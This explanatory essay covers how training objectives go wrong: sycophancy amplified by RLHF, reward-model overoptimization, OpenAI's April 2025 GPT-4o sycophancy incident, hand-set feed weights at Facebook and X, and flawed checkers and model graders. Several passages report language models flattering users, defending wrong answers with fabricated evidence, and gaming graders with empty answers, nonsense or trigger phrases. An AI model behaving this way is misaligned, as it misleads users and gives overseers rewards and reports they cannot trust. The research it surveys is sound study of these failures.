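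Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and these score half a point higher than answers that correct the user. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training with the KL penalty, if it fully converges, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With λ = 0.25, the agreeing answers become 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, and their share rises from 20% to 65%.

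*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the general case of this mechanism. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. The paper also proposes a change to training that prevents agreement from rising but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

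Whether agreeing answers score higher depends on the data and the question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A blanket penalty on agreement is therefore a poor remedy. Fein and colleagues had this difficulty when they tried to remove agreement from a reward model's internal calculations. Their method worked fairly well for length and doubt, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Before any correction, the five reward models sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they got right when the user suggested nothing.

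Developers often check labels by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check can miss errors that raters share because they work under the same conditions.

### How far training can push a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a language model is pushed toward higher reward model scores. Using human judgments would have taken too many labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then raise the proxy's score and check the gold score at every step.

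They defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The simplest way to raise the score is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further selection works against it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5:

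| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing the best of 60,000 answers by proxy score gives a worse result than choosing the best of 100. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't see that the gold score has peaked. Independent, normally distributed errors alone could not make the gold score fall, so the proxy must also have had other kinds of error.

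The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), but moved much further from the starting model for the same gain, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. Larger reward models and more data both helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given distance, but the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

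Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in these methods too. The curve for reinforcement learning also fit them, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward.

The 2022 experiments did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increased by only 40% as the data increased 500-fold. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fit about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the sharply diminishing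 returns.

Their theory also gives developers a rule for when to stop optimizing. The allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so for best-of-n, n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or in reinforcement learning.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing a safe reward model. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer reached a higher peak when trained with the judges that answered immediately.

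In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, the writer paired with an untrained judge of the same size was rated 542. The researchers also trained the two types of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold ratings came from another model, and a smaller follow-up with a different model was inconclusive. Still, the results give developers a good reason to test a reward model by training against it, as well as checking its accuracy on stored examples.

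### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

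The postmortem gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer starts to win when the primary signal's weight falls below 60%, even though neither signal has changed. An engineer can read the weights, but can't work out that threshold without knowing how both learned signals score the two kinds of answer.

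OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so this test partly repeated the signal added to training. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

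The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to identify the fault and about five days in all to remove it, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

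Users can notice flattery relatively easily. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or selective evidence. Human approval rose while correctness barely changed. User ratings would expose this kind of fault much more slowly, because the users giving them would have been misled.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

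## Hand-set weights over learned predictions in social media feeds

Large social media platforms generally rank posts as X does, by a weighted sum of a learned model's predictions, with the weights set by hand. Engineers can test the predictions against what users do. If the model gives each of 1,000 posts a 2% chance of a reply, about 20 of them should get one. They can't test the weights this way, because no record of behavior shows whether a reply is worth five likes or fifty, so someone has to decide. The company can also change the weights without retraining the model, so it can change how the whole feed is ranked by editing a few numbers.

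### How Facebook set its weights in 2018

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and began using it to rank the News Feed in early 2018. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, later disclosed internal documents about it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on those documents, gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

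| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment had to contain at least five different tokens to count as significant. A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, less than two emoji reactions at full value.

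Facebook chose these numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having a post reshared because they saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

The company also analyzed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and from these it predicted how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. This prediction doesn't measure how meaningful the feedback is, because a comment that starts a quarrel can also lead its recipient to post again.

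Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that the surveys looked limited because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and run three tests on some of its users before the launch.

By Facebook's own measures, MSI did well at first. Interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed all rose during 2018. But in April the company found that the metric was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was balancing MSI with more video in 11 countries.

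### What five points for anger did to the ranking

Suppose Facebook's models predict how 1,000 people will respond to two posts, and every response counts at full value. The numbers of responses are invented, but the weights are the ones Facebook used in early 2018.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point each) | 100, giving 100 | 250, giving 250 |
| Angry reactions (5 points each) | 20, giving 100 | 0 |
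| Significant comments (30 points each) | 4, giving 120 | 2, giving 60 |
| **Score** | 320 | 310 |
| **Score with anger at zero** | 220 | 310 |

Post A ranks higher although far fewer people like it, because 20 angry reactions add as much as 100 likes. If the weight on anger were zero and the other weights stayed the same, Post A would lose by 90 points. The order flips once the weight on anger falls below 4.5. A more accurate model wouldn't help, since the predictions in the table could already be exactly right.

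Setting the weight on angry reactions to zero also leaves the weight on comments unchanged. Post A's four comments add more to its score than its angry reactions did, and the comments may be just as angry.

### From the first warnings to a weight of zero

Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, before it introduced MSI. According to the Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the company reasoned that an emoji showed a stronger response because choosing one took an extra step. It also tended to give very high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. In public, it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

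In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced, an employee asked whether the fivefold weight would give the feed a higher ratio of controversial to agreeable posts. The documents also contain a warning that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Anyone who knew the weight and had some idea of what makes people react to a post could see these risks without understanding the learned model.

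Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to click the angry reaction to signal that they disliked something, but under the formula those clicks made Facebook show similar content more often.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction from five points to four. In the example, that would have put post B narrowly ahead, 310 to 300, but a post that drew more anger would still have won.

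Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, low-quality news and misinformation about politics and health. The reactions mattered because of this concentration, which would not have been visible in overall totals. According to a 2020 document, users gave 429 million angry reactions and 63 billion likes a week. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would add only about 3% as many points as the likes.

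In April 2019 the company introduced a way to demote posts that received disproportionate anger, though it is unclear from the documents how this was used or what effect it had. By July employees were circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A version from late 2019 would have set "love" and "sad" at four points because they were safer. One employee called the change an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than identifying toxic comments, which was technically difficult.

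At the last minute, Facebook rejected a plan to expand the measures worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between reactions, and hence between emotions. Others raised the idea again later that year, and one suggested removing the angry button, but the weights did not change.

Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions in 2020, after more research showed that users consistently disliked getting them on their own posts. It first cut all reactions to 1.5 points. In September, according to Merrill and Oremus, it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two points. Metz describes an internal post from September 15, with the change planned for around October 1. Employees had also considered 0.5 points for anger instead of zero, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend to outsiders.

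Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Facebook changed several other weights around the same time, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not account for the whole improvement.

The readable weight helped employees identify the problem early and made it simple to fix. But they didn't have the authority to fix it, and the company took about three years to do so.

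### Comments, campaigns and scores without a limit

In the 2020 revision, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. The weight on live video could reach 600. According to one internal document, this was partly responsible for the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

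Politicians and publishers didn't know the weights, but they could see which posts did well. According to an internal note from April 2019, several European parties complained that MSI rewarded provocative, low-quality content and that engagement with their positive and policy posts had fallen dramatically. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

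Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, and nobody seems to have checked these estimates against the posts. But Facebook had found a similar incentive for publishers. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them drew more negative comments. Its author looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

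Facebook tried to limit harmful posts by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed a post well down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with that score would still rank first after its score was halved.

Dividing by two is about as transparent as a rule can be, but someone had to look at the actual scores as well as the rule to notice the fault. Google's S-shaped curves avoid this fault because they can't produce a number above 1.

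Facebook said that its software could use more than 10,000 signals to predict engagement, so the weights explain only part of why one post outranks another. Facebook once had an internal tool that helped employees understand a post's ranking, much like the debugging window at Google. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a document in which an employee regrets the loss of the tool.

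### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights from leaked documents, while Twitter published its own after Elon Musk bought the company. On March 31, 2023, Twitter released much of the source code for its recommendations. According to the company, the repository includes a neural network for ranking posts, a user reputation score based on PageRank, and filters that remove or demote posts.

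The main code contains a parameter for each weight but not the weight's actual value. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the code by ernests, explains that the default of zero is only a placeholder. X can set the parameter for replies that the author answers anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 without deploying new code.

Twitter published the actual values separately. In the first version a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from a research center at New York University. Twitter soon revised the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the later weights:

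| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 |
| Negative feedback | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

Twitter withheld its training data and trained models to protect users' safety and privacy, according to a company statement quoted in mjtsai's *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that without them, nobody outside the company could use the code to explain why Twitter recommended a particular tweet. He also considers the data much more important than the code, because two models trained on the same data by different methods generally behave more alike than two models trained by the same method on different data.

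People can misjudge the effect of a weight even when it is public. Twitter's published ranking code multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by between two and four, but those tweets did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people. A higher score shows a tweet to more users, whose responses affect its later scores, and the outcome varies from tweet to tweet. Only Twitter could run the experiments needed to measure the average effect.

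Narayanan still learned from the formula's large weight on negative feedback that users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. Twitter also appeared to give no weight to how long someone paused over a tweet, which he approved of because people often stare at things they would never share.

### What X released in 2026

Twitter, by then renamed X, later replaced this ranking system with one built around a transformer. It published the new code in January 2026. Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The releases have differed in what they contain:

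| Release | Weights in the score | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately from the code | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Named, but without their values | A small version |
| August 2026 | Working values published | A ranker that outsiders can run |

*X just open sourced its algorithm*, by helloai, noted that the May code referred to the weights but left out the file with their values. X did include a trained "mini" model in an archive of about 3 GB, so anyone could run the system from start to finish. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the working weights followed on August 13. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, and X's Keith Coleman said that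 outsiders could run the ranker themselves. X has announced code, weights and models, but not the records of user behavior the models learned from.

The 2023 ranking network used about 6,000 features, according to *Reference & Glossary* by ernests. X has since dropped hand-engineered features but still sets weights by hand. The example below applies five of the August weights to invented predictions for one viewer and one post.

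| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.0500 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | +0.0200 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.0534** |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply probabilities predicted for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, many people mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because they divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have any effect.

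A large weight also magnifies errors in the prediction. If the model puts the chance of a report at 4 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the total drops to −0.0168, and X places the post below every post with a positive score. An outsider can read the weight of −234 but can't tell from it whether the model is accurate to within 3 in 10,000.

Several written rules adjust the total. When the author and viewer follow each other, X raises the reply weight on original posts from 5 to 20, which would nearly quadruple the total in the example. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. It can also move one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in the feed.

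X's rule for repeated posts by one author leaves the second with 62.5% of its score, the third with 43.75% and the fourth with about 34%. These figures fit a simple formula, in which k is the number of posts by the same author already counted:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k

The multiplier never falls below a quarter, so a very strong tenth post can still appear. X set both this minimum and the rate of decline by hand. The August formula also adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, whereas the 2023 formula apparently gave viewing time no weight. About two minutes of predicted viewing adds as much as a like predicted with certainty.

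X has kept changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. It changed in four steps, the first two of exactly 10% each. Mick describes this as a rising penalty, but X also raised the weight on likes from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so one "not interested" went from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. It did become heavier relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number would leave the order of the weighted sums unchanged, so a critic has to compare the ratios between weights.

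### What an outsider can conclude about X

With the August release, a critic can calculate the weighted sum for any assumed set of predictions, dispute a weight, and see when X changes it. Some settings are still not public. By December X was labeling posts that fish for replies, and its description says that predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. Mick found the labels and the code that looks them up, but the final switch for this rule was not public, so Mick thought X had probably turned it on but couldn't confirm it.

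Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk said that X would open all of its code after a security review and invite third parties to compare it with the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The comparison would also have to cover the settings and the trained model, since changing either can change the ranking even if the code stays the same.

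The weights can't show whether the model predicts more engagement for certain people's posts. If it has learned that users often like posts by a famous account, it will predict more likes for that account's next post, even though the weight on likes is 0.5 for everyone. Researchers could test for this by giving the model identical posts under different authors' names. They could try this on the mini model from May, but the results might not hold for the much larger system that ranks the real feed.

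X also lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file that shows whether X applied any labels to their account or posts. The file could reveal a demotion that the public code wouldn't, but it contains only aggregate figures and doesn't explain the ranking of any single post.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Regulators can demand records that X doesn't publish. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems and undergo independent audits. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine* covered the January code release together with the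 fine, but the fine did not concern the ranking formula.

In January 2026, the Commission widened its inquiry to include the risks of X's move to recommendations based on Grok. X was also under an EU order to preserve data about its algorithm through 2026, according to Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X's New Algorithm*. If that data includes internal experiments, investigators could learn how changes in the weights affected what people saw, and what X's employees knew about it. Outsiders learned this about Facebook only from Haugen's documents.

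## Program checkers and model graders in training language models

A reward model estimates which answer people would prefer. When a math problem has a known solution, developers can instead have a program compare the language model's answer with the solution and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on tests. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, made the method popular.

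DeepSeek chose rules for their resistance to reward hacking, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in checkers and model graders. Rules also take little compute to run and need no human labels. Gupta and Joshi's evidence supports DeepSeek's choice, but not the stronger claim in an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that rules effectively end reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

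### How a checker and a model grader judge the same answer

Suppose a problem asks for the chance of drawing a red marble from a bag of four red and four blue ones. The answer key contains 1/2, and the model ends its working with 0.5. A checker usually handles this in three steps.

1. **Extraction.** The prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box. The program finds the mark and copies what is inside. If it finds no mark, the answer may get nothing, however good the working.
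2. **Normalization.** The program removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces or two ways of typesetting the same fraction.
3. **Comparison.** The program compares the result with the key as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebra.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers. One mainly compares text, so it could reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. The other two parse mathematical notation and can match those answers, but even they may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" unless someone has written a rule for units.

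A model grader is a language model that judges whether an answer agrees with the answer key, often with the question also provided. A generative grader writes out some reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative grader outputs the verdict directly. Either could accept "50%, like a fair coin" without a hand-written rule about percentages. But when a program checker wrongly rejects an answer, an engineer can print the text after each step to find the faulty one. A generative grader's reasoning offers clues about its verdict, but the engineer has no line of code to correct.

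The reward then enters a training method such as GRPO, which DeepSeek-R1 used. The model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a checker accepts the only two correct answers out of eight, those two have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If it wrongly rejects one of the two because of its format, the remaining accepted answer gets +2.65, and the rejected correct answer gets −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

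### Accuracy on stored answers and in training

Huang and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of checkers and model graders. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math datasets and had language models write two answers to each problem, for a total of 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

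When the three checkers graded answers from one strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, recall was below 60%. Recall was also lower for strong models than for weak ones, apparently because strong models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the model improves.

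Adding a model grader recovered some of these answers. In the hybrid design, the grader evaluates only answers the checker has rejected, so it can't overturn a correct acceptance. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and measured its average score on six math benchmarks. The score rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the checker alone, and to 57.3 when a small, general-purpose language model was added as the grader, which increased training time by about 26%. More training with the checker alone did not close the gap.

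The researchers then fine-tuned the grader on examples of grading to try to improve it. It became more accurate on stored answers, but after about 450 training steps, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model in training had learned to submit almost empty answers or long runs of meaningless text, which the grader accepted. The model's best benchmark score before this decline was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 reached with the checker. GPT-4o is also a model grader and might have made mistakes, but benchmark scores fell along with its assessments.

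Huang and colleagues tested which graders had this weakness by replacing real answers to 471 problems with 13 types of nonsense or misleading text. The table shows the highest success rate among six representative types, and accuracy on answers that a checker had rejected.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Wrongly accepted under the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, generative (1.5 billion parameters) | 68% | 49% | 25.5% |
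| The same model after fine-tuning | 73% | 62% | 35.0% |
| general-verifier, fine-tuned and generative | 90% | 86% | 28.5% |
| xVerify, discriminative (3 billion) | 90% | 78% | 1.1% |
| xVerify, discriminative (0.5 billion) | 79% | 62% | 0.4% |

The grader with the best accuracy on stored answers, general-verifier, accepted more than a quarter of the fake answers under one attack. Reasoning judges of stories had a similar problem in experiments by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov. The smallest discriminative grader resisted every attack shown, so size alone can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer the reasoning a generative grader writes before its verdict, a step that discriminative graders don't have.

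They also trained a model against the larger xVerify grader. The grader's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the model did not collapse. This is promising, but both discriminative graders came from the same developers, and the trained model was small.

Many attacks succeeded against the general-purpose grader in the first row, yet the training run that used it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues think the 7-billion-parameter model wasn't capable enough to find the grader's weaknesses. If so, the absence of hacking when training a small model is only weak evidence that a stronger model wouldn't exploit the same grader.

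### Combining both kinds of error in one number

Gupta and Joshi describe a common measure of how well a checker or grader separates right answers from wrong ones:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers rejected. A perfect judge has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. A negative J means wrong answers get a higher average reward than correct ones.

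Cai and colleagues measured both rates on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last three columns follow from them.

| | False positives | False negatives | Average reward for a correct answer | Average reward for a wrong answer | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Model grader | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |

J is the difference between the two average rewards. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels any reward that right and wrong answers share, so the difference is what drives learning. If errors are random, the model grader's signal here is 56% as strong as the checker's. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the exact figure.)

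Models can learn from a weak reward signal. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after reversing the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J = 0.2. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. When they reversed half the rewards, making J zero, the model failed to learn.

J does not fully predict the results of training, even when errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In tests on code by Rad and colleagues, two runs had a J of 0.3, but the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

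Rewards that ignore the answers have J = 0, yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Huang and colleagues also used a Qwen model, though a general one rather than the math version. Prior exposure to the test would raise the scores for every grader they compared, so it is less likely to explain the differences between the graders.

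### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J treats a false positive as bad luck that could happen to any wrong answer. Many real errors depend on something in the answer, such as a particular phrase, and a model can learn to include it. In an invented example, a model's answers start out as follows:

- 30% are correct, and the checker accepts nine in ten of them at random.
- 0.7% are wrong but contain a phrase that makes the checker accept them every time.
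- 69.3% are wrong in other ways, and the checker rejects them all.

The checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J = 0.89, almost the same as for the checker in the table. But an answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while a correct answer earns 0.9 on average. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ), as with reward models. With a weak penalty of λ = 0.02, the ratio of answers with the phrase to correct answers grows by a factor of 148. If training fully converges, 78% of the answers contain the phrase and 22% are correct.

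Nearly all wrong answers now pass, so J has fallen to about −0.1 even though the checker hasn't changed. If the same 1% of errors had been random, wrong answers would have scored only 0.01 on average, and correct answers would have easily outscored them.

Egashira and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment with arithmetic problems. When their checker accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word, the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. With a different trigger, the model's progress stopped at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger by chance at the start and how much reward it gained by doing so. Using an exact checker at every second step prevented the collapse, though the model kept producing the trigger.

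Model graders can have such triggers without anyone planting them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a grader that tended to accept the opening words of a solution, even when no solution followed. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one such opening. Li, Wu and Liu found that five of ten training runs against another grader collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

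Fine-tuning the grader on the triggers already found prevented all eight of the collapses seen across two datasets. However, another search found new triggers that fooled the retrained graders between 9% and 31% of the time. After closing a loophole in a rule, an engineer can read the rule to confirm that the loophole is gone, although there may be others, whereas retraining a grader gives no such confirmation.

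In the phrase example, the average reward rises from 0.28 to 0.98 as the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 22%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out exactly when this happens. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of the total. They become rarer while the reward rises when:

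p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, accepted correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of all answers. The problem can then get worse, because wrong answers contribute more to the next update as they make up more of the accepted ones.

Moya and colleagues also prove that logging cannot fix this if all the information about correctness comes from the checker. The log of prompts, answers and rewards would be the same if the accepted answers containing the phrase were correct, so no program can tell the two cases apart from the log alone. Someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

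### Loopholes and faulty settings in checkers

According to Gupta and Joshi, the direction of a judge's errors depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, and generative graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but both have exceptions. One learned grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers while rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Its J of 0.59 is close to the MATH-500 grader's 0.50, yet it would reward a model for far fewer wrong answers.

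A checker that accepts wrong answers can be especially easy to exploit because it behaves the same way every time. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which a model must find the general rule behind a set of labeled examples. The checker tested only whether the model's output gave each example its correct label. Models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The reward and the models' real performance began to diverge after about 250 steps. They did not diverge with a stricter checker that also applied each answer to logically equivalent versions of the puzzle.

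The original checker correctly tested a property that usually goes with having found the rule. Anyone reading the code could have noticed that a list of labels would also pass. But as in OpenAI's boat race, being able to read the proxy helped only if somebody thought of that way of exploiting it.

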